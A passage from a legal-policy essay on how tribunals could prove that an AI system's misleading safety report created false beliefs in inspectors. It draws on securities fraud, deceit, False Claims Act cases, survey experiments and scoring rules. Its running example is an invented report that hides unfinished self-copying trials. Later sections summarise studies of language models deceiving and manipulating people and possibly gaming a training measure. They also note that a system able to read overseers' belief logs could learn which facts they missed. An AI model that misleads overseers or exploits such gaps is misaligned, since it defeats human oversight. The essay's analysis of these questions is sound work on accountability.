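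The Supreme Court also held in *Basic* that a defendant can defeat the presumption of reliance with any evidence that breaks the link between the statement and the price, or between the price and the investor's decision. For example, the professionals who set the price might have known about the merger talks, or an investor might have known the denials were false but sold anyway for unrelated reasons. Justice White, who dissented in part, agreed that the presumption had to be rebuttable, because otherwise the law would become a form of insurance for investors. But he thought Congress should decide whether to build economic theories into the law of fraud.

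Halliburton asked the Court to abandon the presumption, citing evidence that markets often absorb information slowly or irrationally. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the presumption rests on the more modest idea that market professionals generally consider important public statements and so affect prices. He divided it into a presumption that the statement affected the price and a presumption that the investor relied on the price. The Court kept both, but it allowed defendants to show, before a judge certifies a class action, that the statement had no effect on the price. Justice Thomas and two colleagues would have overruled *Basic*.

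Most oversight has no equivalent of a share price. Panel members do not trade on one another's information, and no single number changes when one of them spots a mistake. The practical reasons for the presumption are also weaker, since a tribunal can question four inspectors much more easily than thousands of anonymous shareholders.

The closest equivalent would be a shared risk score. Suppose a regulator's software reads every developer's reports and gives each system a score from 0 to 10, and officials approve any system that scores below 5 without reading the reports themselves. The conditions from *Basic* could then apply in an adapted form:

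| Condition for a share price | Equivalent for a risk score |
|---|---|
| The statement was public | The statement entered the data behind the score |
| It was material | A reasonable overseer would consider it important |
| The market was efficient | The score generally responds to new information |
| The investor traded before the truth came out | The official approved the system before anyone corrected the score |

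Here a tribunal could enter the correct figures and run the software again, so it would not need to presume that the false statement affected the score. If the score rises from 4.2 to 4.4, the false statement did not affect the approval. If it rises to 7.5, the official relied on the statement indirectly. Economists cannot rerun a share price in this way, so they have to estimate the effect from how the price moved around the time of the news.

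However, a score lacks one of the market's main safeguards, which is that traders can make money by finding wrong prices. An official may gain nothing by questioning a score. The software could also ignore the facts that matter most. If so, a false report about them would not affect the score, and the developer would have a defence based on the regulator's bad software. The Danish tax authority's weak checks caused a similar problem.

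A drafter could instead drop the reliance requirement. Fisch argues in *The Trouble with Basic* that many lower courts had already recognised that the requirement was unsuitable for impersonal markets, and that *Basic* retreated from that position. On this view, the presumption of reliance was a compromise, although later critics saw it as too generous to investors.

### Regulators, and investors who never read

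The SEC does not have to prove reliance when it enforces Rule 10b-5. In a private claim, reliance connects the false statement to the investor's loss, as the Supreme Court explained in *Halliburton*. The SEC doesn't need that connection because it isn't claiming compensation for a loss of its own. A regulator or treaty commission enforcing an AI safety rule is in much the same position, which is a good argument against requiring proof that an inspector acted on a false belief.

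British law gives investors a comparable claim under section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and its Schedule 10A. As Lewis Silkin explain, it compensates shareholders for losses from misleading statements or dishonest omissions in a listed company's published information. At least one senior manager must have known that a statement was untrue or misleading, or been reckless about it. The main claims compare as follows:

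| Claim | Must someone be at fault? | Must the claimant prove reliance? | Is silence about a required fact enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor under Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes | Yes, but a court may presume it | No |
| SEC under Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes | No | No, but the SEC can enforce disclosure rules separately |
| Investor under section 11 | No, for the company | Generally no | Yes |
| Investor under section 90A | Yes | Yes, and it must be reasonable | Only if a manager dishonestly concealed the fact |

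Section 90A has no presumption like the one in *Basic*, so English judges have had to decide whether investors can rely on statements they never read. In *Allianz v Barclays* (2024), some investors argued that they had followed the share price, which reflected the bank's published information. Mr Justice Leech applied the test for deceit and struck out their claims. He held that the investors, or someone who influenced their decisions, must have read and considered the information.

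In *Various Claimants v Standard Chartered* (2025), Mr Justice Michael Green allowed similar claims from more than 200 institutional investors to go to trial, because the law was still developing. The parties settled before trial, according to Slaughter and May's *Implications of Ivanishvili for securities litigation*.

The Privy Council's decision in Ivanishvili's case then removed the requirement of conscious awareness on which *Allianz* had partly relied. Slaughter and May suggest that it could now be enough for an investor to have assumed the published information was correct. *Gordon v Selico*, the dry-rot case, gives this some support, because a false statement can alter the price an investor sees, as the cover-up altered what the buyer saw.

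But the investor must still show that the statement caused a false belief and that the belief affected a decision. A fund that has to buy every share in an index regardless of price may be unable to show this. Travers Smith's *Stop Right Now! The Privy Council Strips Back the Essentials of Deceit* adds that passive investors will struggle with ambiguous statements, because someone who never read a statement can hardly have understood it in its false sense.

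Many overseers are passive in the same way, such as a panel member who follows the chair or a safety team that trusts its monitor. After *Ivanishvili*, an overseer can be deceived by a report without consciously considering it, but an official who would have signed regardless of the report is in the same position as the index fund.

Schedule 10A also requires the investor's reliance to be reasonable, even though it already requires the company's managers to have been dishonest or reckless. The case for requiring reasonable reliance is stronger when a developer can be fined for an honest mistake and the person who relied on the report is a professional. The fourth member's trust in the chair would be reasonable if the panel's procedure made the chair responsible for reading the report, but much harder to defend if it required every member to read it.

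## How a tribunal could show that a belief was formed

A tribunal can check a safety report against the test logs, but it can only infer what an inspector believed after reading the report. It can base that inference on what the inspector wrote, said and did, or on how similar people respond to the same report. Courts hearing deceit claims face the same task. Most of the evidence they use concerns the listener, so it is just as useful under a rule that doesn't require proof that the speaker was dishonest.

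### Records made at the time

The best evidence is usually something the overseer wrote before anyone knew about a problem. Suppose the chair of the invented panel emailed a colleague on the day of the vote: "All 200 runs finished and nothing copied itself, so I'm signing." The chair put the disputed belief in writing and had no reason at that point to invent it. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt, who later wrote the Privy Council's judgment in Ivanishvili's case, advised judges in commercial disputes to rely mainly on documents and known facts, and very little on memories of conversations. The Court of Appeal said in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that this was not a general rule and that judges must still weigh the testimony.

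Few records are as clear as that email. Minutes often repeat a report's own words, so an entry such as "the panel noted no self-copying in 200 trials" shows what the headline said but not how anyone understood it. If an AI tool drafted the minutes, perhaps nobody on the panel chose those words.

Access logs are more objective. If the chair reads 250 words a minute and had a 5,000-word report open for four minutes, the chair read at most a fifth of it. If the chair never opened the appendix, the chair did not learn from it about the 40 unfinished trials it described. But the logs don't show what the chair concluded from the headline, or whether the chair was reading while the report was open.

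Informal messages tend to be more candid, but they are often ambiguous. Prosecutors in the Boeing case relied on a 2016 message in which Mark Forkner told a colleague that he had basically lied to the regulators, but he had added "unknowingly", which supported the defence.

A tribunal can also treat missing records as evidence. The insurer that Ivanishvili sued deliberately withheld many documents, including some that revealed a department for monitoring assets, and did not call its managers from that time as witnesses. The trial judge drew adverse inferences from this, and Lord Leggatt approved. A tribunal could draw similar inferences against a developer that deletes its reviewers' messages, or a regulator that refuses to produce its inspectors' notes. The inference depends on how a party behaves during the case, so it works even if the original report was an honest mistake. It is much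 weaker when a party deleted the records under a routine policy before any dispute arose.

### What witnesses remember and what they stand to gain

Knowing how things turned out changes how people remember their earlier opinions. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that when students thought an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

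An inspector who was 95% sure that all 200 trials had finished may honestly remember having doubts after learning that some had not. Hindsight can also distort the tribunal's judgment. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) gave people the same evidence about a city's flood risk. Among those deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should pay for a precaution, while 57% of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not paying. A tribunal that knows about the unfinished trials will probably overestimate how obvious they were, and may conclude that the chair must have noticed.

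Hindsight leads witnesses to understate their false beliefs, but self-interest often leads them to exaggerate. An official who approved a dangerous system benefits from claiming to have been deceived, since the likely alternative is admitting that they did not read all the material. If the rule ignores carelessness, the official risks nothing by making this claim. There is no reason to expect the exaggeration to cancel out the effect of hindsight.

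A developer can be both the overseer and the accused, because its own safety team is usually the first to check a system. If the rule makes the developer liable when its system misleads that team, the team's members help their employer by saying they recognised that the output was false. But this testimony may also hurt the developer, because if the team knew that the system's safety figures were false and the developer passed them to a regulator anyway, the developer would lose any defence of good faith.

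The account that witnesses prefer to give depends on the penalties. If the fine for a misleading system is $2 million and the fine for knowingly misinforming the regulator is $10 million, they would rather say they were fooled. If the regulator can prove only the first offence, they would rather say they knew the truth. A tribunal should give most weight to testimony that hurts the witness's own side and take statements before anyone knows what the charges will be.

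### What the overseer did

Conduct is easier to prove than memory, but the same act can fit several states of mind. How strongly an act supports a finding of belief depends on how much more likely someone who believed the claim would be to do it than someone who doubted it. The figures below are invented and apply to a tribunal that thought belief and doubt equally likely before it considered the act.

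| What the inspector did | Chance if they believed the claim | Chance if they doubted it | Probability that they believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the approval | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Cancelled a repeat of the trials | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Asked for the raw logs before signing | 10% | 50% | 17% |

A signature is weak evidence that an inspector believed a claim, because inspectors often sign despite doubts. Ward and colleagues' test of acceptance has the same limitation, because it is hard to infer from a routine signature what the inspector would have done if the claim had been false. Cancelling a repeat of the trials is much stronger evidence, since few people who suspected a gap in the trials would give up the chance to fill it.

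### What the overseer did on learning the truth

American courts give a lot of weight to how an agency reacts when it discovers that someone misinformed it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), brought under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. A teenager died after reacting badly to medication prescribed by a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents alleged that the clinic billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for treatment by staff who lacked the required licences and supervision.

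The clinic's billing codes named particular kinds of therapy, which implied that qualified people had provided them. The Supreme Court held that such claims could be misleading half-truths, but only if the missing fact was material to the decision to pay. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that someone broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. The Court gave the example of a health contractor who ignores a rule to buy American-made staplers. According to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016), the First Circuit reconsidered the parents' complaint under this test and again allowed it to proceed.

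Later that year, the First Circuit drew a stronger conclusion from a regulator's inaction. Judge Kayatta's opinion in *D'Agostino v. EV3, Inc., et al* (2016) concerned Onyx, a liquid that surgeons inject to block malformed blood vessels in the brain, which the FDA approved in 2005. Jeffrey D'Agostino, a former sales representative, alleged that the manufacturer had misled the FDA about how it would market Onyx, how thoroughly it would train surgeons, and the safety record of the same molecule in another product. Public insurers paid for Onyx only because the FDA had approved it, so D'Agostino argued that the false statements had led to every payment.

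D'Agostino argued that it was enough that the statements "could have" influenced the FDA. Kayatta replied that the statements had to have actually caused the approval. In the six years since D'Agostino raised the allegations, the FDA had apparently not demanded a recall or a new label, although it had clear power to withdraw an approval that rested on an untrue statement. The court held that the claim failed because of this inaction.

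As part of the court's reasoning, Kayatta asked how anyone could prove what the FDA would have done otherwise: "Would competing experts read someone's mind?" Former officials might hold one view and current officials another. He also worried that a jury of six could in effect take a product off the market when the FDA saw no need to, and that applicants might overwhelm the agency with data to protect themselves. In *Nargol v DePuy Orthopaedics Inc* (2017), he extended the holding to a case about artificial hips. According to FDA Law Blog's *How Much Detail Do You Want?* (2017), the FDA had not retracted its clearance of those devices after learning of problems.

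Other courts are more flexible. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) reviewed a decade of decisions and found that the government's reaction is only one factor among several, so a claim does not fail just because it alleges nothing about past enforcement. Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro expect few cases like *Petratos v. Genentech*, in which the whistleblower had essentially conceded that the FDA would have acted the same way if it had known the truth.

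This reasoning does not depend on the speaker's dishonesty, but it addresses a different element from belief. An agency that keeps an approval in place may show that the truth would not have changed its decision, but it may still have believed the false statement. If the chair learns about the 40 unfinished trials and says "I would have signed anyway", the chair had a false belief that made no difference to the decision. The bare rule covers that case, unlike a rule that requires reliance in action.

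The later history of Onyx suggests that an agency can also have other reasons for doing nothing. In December 2018 ev3 agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour over the product. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, said in *Medical Device Maker ev3 Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $17.9 Million* that FDA officials had told the company's executives in 2008 that they had specific safety concerns about uses outside the brain, and that sales staff went on promoting those uses. So the FDA had been unhappy with the company for years but left the approval alone. But the plea does not show that D'Agostino was right, because it seems to describe unapproved marketing, not fraud in obtaining the approval (Thomas and Walsh, 2018, *The Other Shoe Drops on ev3*).

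An AI regulator might leave a system in use because hospitals depend on it or because the developer has fixed the fault. If the developer has retired the model, there may be no approval left to withdraw. The regulator may also bring the case itself, unlike the FDA in *D'Agostino*. It could then create evidence for its own side by revoking an approval shortly before the hearing, so revocation should count for less than inaction.

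An overseer's immediate reaction is often better evidence of belief than its eventual decision. If the second panel member mentions the unfinished trials and the chair replies within a minute, "I thought they all ran", the chair has not had time to think about blame, and the reply shows what the chair believed until then.

### Surveys with a control group

A tribunal can also show the same report to other people. American courts have long used this method in false-advertising cases under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue their competitors. If an advertisement is literally false, the court generally presumes that it deceived consumers. If it is literally true but misleading, the plaintiff normally has to show what consumers took it to mean, usually with a survey.

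Some people give the wrong answer whatever they see, because they guess, hold an earlier belief or misread the question. The survey expert therefore shows a second group a control version of the advertisement, identical except that it omits the disputed element. The expert subtracts the control group's error rate from the first group's and attributes the difference to the disputed element.

This method measures how an audience responds, so a drafter can use it in a rule that does not require intent. Some American courts also presume that an advertiser who deliberately tried to mislead consumers succeeded, but that presumption depends on intent, as does the FTC's presumption about intended meanings.

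Suppose a tribunal recruits 120 inspectors whose training and experience match the chair's and randomly divides them into two groups of 60. The first group reads the original report, headlined "no successful self-copying in 200 trials". The second reads a corrected version whose headline also mentions the 40 unfinished trials. Afterwards, 25 inspectors in the first group believe that all 200 trials finished, compared with 7 in the second.

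The rates are 41.7% and 11.7%, a difference of 30 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 45 points. The original wording therefore almost certainly misled some inspectors, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The control should state the same facts in the clearest practical wording. A corrected headline in red capitals would make the difference too large, and leaving the 40 trials in the appendix would make it too small. The parties would probably argue more about the choice of control than about the arithmetic.

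Publicity is another problem in AI cases. After a serious accident, most qualified inspectors will have heard about the unfinished trials, so they can't read the report as the chair did. An expert could disguise the report by changing the names and numbers, but a specialist might still recognise it. There may also be fewer than 120 suitable people. Both problems are smaller if the developer runs the experiment before deployment and keeps the results.

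### From a group to one official

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined a quantity that comes close to what the tribunal needs. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that someone who received the original report and formed the false belief would not have formed it with the corrected report. The experiment gives a minimum value:

(25/60 − 7/60) ÷ (25/60) = 18/25 = 72%

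Because the versions were assigned at random, about 7 of the first 60 inspectors would have formed the false belief even if they had read the corrected report. At most, all 7 are among the 25 whom the original misled, so at least 18 of those 25 would have avoided the mistake with better wording.

The figure is exactly 72% if the corrected report never misleads anyone whom the original would not have misled. If it sometimes does, perhaps because the extra detail confuses people, fewer of the 25 would have been wrong anyway and the true figure is higher. Both versions of the calculation assume that:

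- chance alone decided who read which report;
- the test inspectors resemble the real official;
- they worked with similar time, tools and pressure;
- the corrected report is the right comparison;
- the questions measured the belief without suggesting an answer.

The 72% figure is also subject to random variation, and its 95% interval is about 40% to 87%. A civil court that asks whether something is more likely than not would find 72% sufficient, but the court could not rule out a true value below 50%.

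The calculation also assumes that the official formed the false belief. Without other evidence of that, the experiment supports only the much weaker claim that the original wording would cause the mistake in about 30% of inspectors like the chair. A survey is therefore better evidence of causation than of belief, and the tribunal still needs the email, the cancelled trials or something similar to prove the belief.

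Even then, a group result does not settle what happened to one person. Suppose that half of each group had dealt with this developer before and knew that it put bad news in appendices:

| Inspectors | Misled by the original | Misled by the corrected version | Minimum probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the developer | 20 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 85% |
| Familiar with the developer | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 20% |
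| All | 25 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 72% |

If the chair was familiar with the developer, the tribunal would do better to use the 20% figure than the overall 72%, although the 20% is a very rough estimate because it comes from so few people. The chair could belong to an even smaller group that nobody tested, such as people who had received a reassuring phone call that morning.

### How AI researchers measure induced beliefs

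Researchers have begun to measure the beliefs that AI systems cause, but in much of this work the listener is software. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models talk to each other in four tasks: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation and bargaining over items. One model was given a list of true-or-false facts. The other played a listener with no reason to be suspicious. A language model estimated what the listener believed about each fact before and after the conversation.

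Their measure, *belief misalignment*, compares the listener's distance from the truth at the two points:

belief misalignment = (distance after − distance before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

The distance is the sum of the errors over all the facts. A listener who gives a 90% probability to something false is 0.9 away from the truth on that fact. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth overall.

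Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.788) than with a count of false statements (0.609), which suggests that people judge deception partly by its effect on the listener. Across eight models that had no instruction to deceive, the average belief misalignment score was 0.41, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. A tribunal would be mistaken to read this as meaning that 41% of beliefs were false.

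The measure has a more serious weakness as evidence, because it adds up the errors on all the facts. Suppose an inspector starts at 50% on three claims, one false and two true. After reading a report, the inspector is at 90% on the false claim and 95% on each of the true ones. The total distance falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the score is −0.5, an improvement. Yet the report has convinced the inspector of the false claim, which is all the bare rule requires. A tribunal would need to score the disputed claim separately.

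The calculation did not use any human's beliefs. The human raters judged conversations as observers, and the listener was built to be trusting. Training against the measure cut one model's score in the house task to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Because the measure also supplied the training reward, some of that drop might come from the model learning to score better on the measure without misleading people less.

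Several 2026 studies used human listeners. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and recorded an answer and a confidence rating for each. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers set the adviser in advance to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

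When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. An inspector who has received four false reports from a system may therefore still believe the fifth, and a developer who told a tribunal otherwise would have a weak argument unless the inspector had found out that the earlier reports were false. However, the first experiment used psychology students, and the questions were ones on which people tend to be unsure, so experienced inspectors might be harder to persuade.

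*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is closer to the survey method because it includes a control group. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a manipulative agent. Those who saw no warnings about the agent's tactics moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal, compared with 3.3 points for those who did. Changes in the group without warnings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 27% of that group moved away from the agent's goal, in the opposite direction to the average.

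Whether a study records the direction of belief change also matters. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports an average change of 15.8 percentage points, but that average includes movement both towards and away from the harmful belief. Its more relevant finding is that participants were about twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief when the model had a hidden harmful incentive.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it before and after a conversation with a model, then a third time after a second conversation that corrected the first. An experiment on safety reports could copy this design. If most test inspectors drop the false belief as soon as they see the appendix, a real inspector who saw the appendix and approved the system probably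 knew the truth.

### Recording beliefs before a dispute

The simplest way to find out what overseers believe is to ask them at the time. A regulator could have each inspector record the probability of a few important claims before opening a report, after reading it and just before voting. For the claim that all 200 trials finished, the panel's log might look like this:

| Panel member | Before the report | After reading | Before the vote |
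|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Second member | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Third member | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Fourth member | 60% | did not read it | 90% |

If the threshold for belief is 80%, the chair and the fourth member believed the false claim and the third member did not. The log also shows when each belief changed, so the tribunal has a much shorter period to investigate. It does not prove what caused the change, since the chair could have received a misleading email while reading the report.

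Inspectors need a reason to record honest figures. A *scoring rule* provides one by comparing each probability with what turns out to be true. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known version in 1950. If an inspector records the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the claim is true and *p*² if it is false. An inspector who really thinks there is a 70% chance has these expected penalties:

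| Recorded probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The honest figure has the lowest expected penalty, whatever the inspector believes. The rule also discourages an official from overstating their confidence so that they can later claim to have been deceived. An official who is 60% sure but writes 95% raises their expected penalty from 0.24 to about 0.36.

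Scoring works only if someone eventually checks the claims. A regulator might audit a random tenth of them without announcing which ones in advance. The penalties must also matter to inspectors. A small bonus will not outweigh the fear of losing a job after an accident, and cautious inspectors may record figures near 50% to avoid a very bad score.

Asking inspectors what they believe can also change what they believe. An inspector who has to say whether all 200 trials finished will probably look for the answer, and may find the appendix. This helps safety, but it makes the log a poor guide to how inspectors read unprompted. A regulator could reduce the effect by choosing a few claims at random from a long list and asking about them only after the inspector closes the report. The log will still miss any claim that nobody thought to put on the list.

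The regulator should keep the log where neither the developer nor its systems can read or alter it. A system that could read the log could learn which facts its overseers had missed, and the log would lose most of its value as evidence if an overseer could edit old entries.

### Rules that do not require proof of belief

A drafter can instead shift the burden of proof. If a system's report contained a false and material statement, and the overseer's job was to read the report, the tribunal would presume that the overseer believed the statement unless the developer proved otherwise. Securities law uses a similar presumption for investors who relied on a market price.

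In most disputes, the overseer holds the best evidence of its own beliefs. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer makes it prove what the overseer was thinking, using emails and access logs that belong to the overseer. Courts can justify that more easily when the developer has lied. For an honest mistake, a presumption would be fair only if the developer could obtain the overseer's records, including any log of its beliefs. When the overseer is the developer's own safety team, however, the developer has all the evidence, so there is a good reason to make it prove that the team was not fooled.

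The presumption makes rulings less accurate when the evidence is thin. Some developers will pay fines even though nobody believed their systems' reports, because they cannot prove that nobody did.

American law on false statements to officials goes further and requires no proof of belief. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government tried to revoke a man's citizenship, partly because he had given a false date and place of birth. The Supreme Court held that a false statement is material if it has a "natural tendency" to affect the official decision, or at least could affect it. The government lost on this point because it had not shown that the true date and place would have mattered to his application.

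*United States v. Gaudin* (1995) applied the same test to false statements on federal mortgage forms. The Court held that a jury must decide materiality, and divided the question into three parts: what statement the defendant made, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement was material to that decision. The test does not require that anyone believed the statement, and American courts have upheld convictions for lying to investigators who already knew the truth.

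For the invented panel, the statement is the headline about 200 trials, and the decision is whether to approve the system. A headline that hides 40 unfinished trials is capable of influencing that decision, at least if the trials stopped for a worrying reason. The tribunal could reach this conclusion without interviewing any panel members, because the test depends on the statement and its setting, not on what a particular reader thought. The advertising test of whether a message is "likely to mislead" works the same way.

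Courts can apply the test strictly or loosely. The False Claims Act defines materiality in nearly the same words as *Kungys*, but in *Escobar* the Supreme Court called the standard "demanding" and looked at how the government actually behaves. The Fourth Circuit found common sense enough in a case about security guards at an Iraqi airbase who had not met their contract's marksmanship standard. Benedetto and colleagues recount that the court thought it obvious that the government would care whether its guards could "shoot straight".

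The natural-tendency test does not require belief, which is the feature that distinguishes a belief-induction rule from an ordinary ban on false statements. It does not require causation either. Like Britain's Fraud Act, the crime in *Gaudin* compensates by requiring a culpable state of mind, in this case that the speaker acted knowingly and wilfully. Without that requirement, a single wrong digit in an important table would be an offence, even if every inspector noticed it at once.

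The test also works less well for accurate statements, because it starts from a false statement and the panel's headline is arguably true. A tribunal would first have to find that the headline implied something false. That would require knowing how inspectors read such headlines, and an experiment like the one with 120 inspectors may be the only reliable way to find out.
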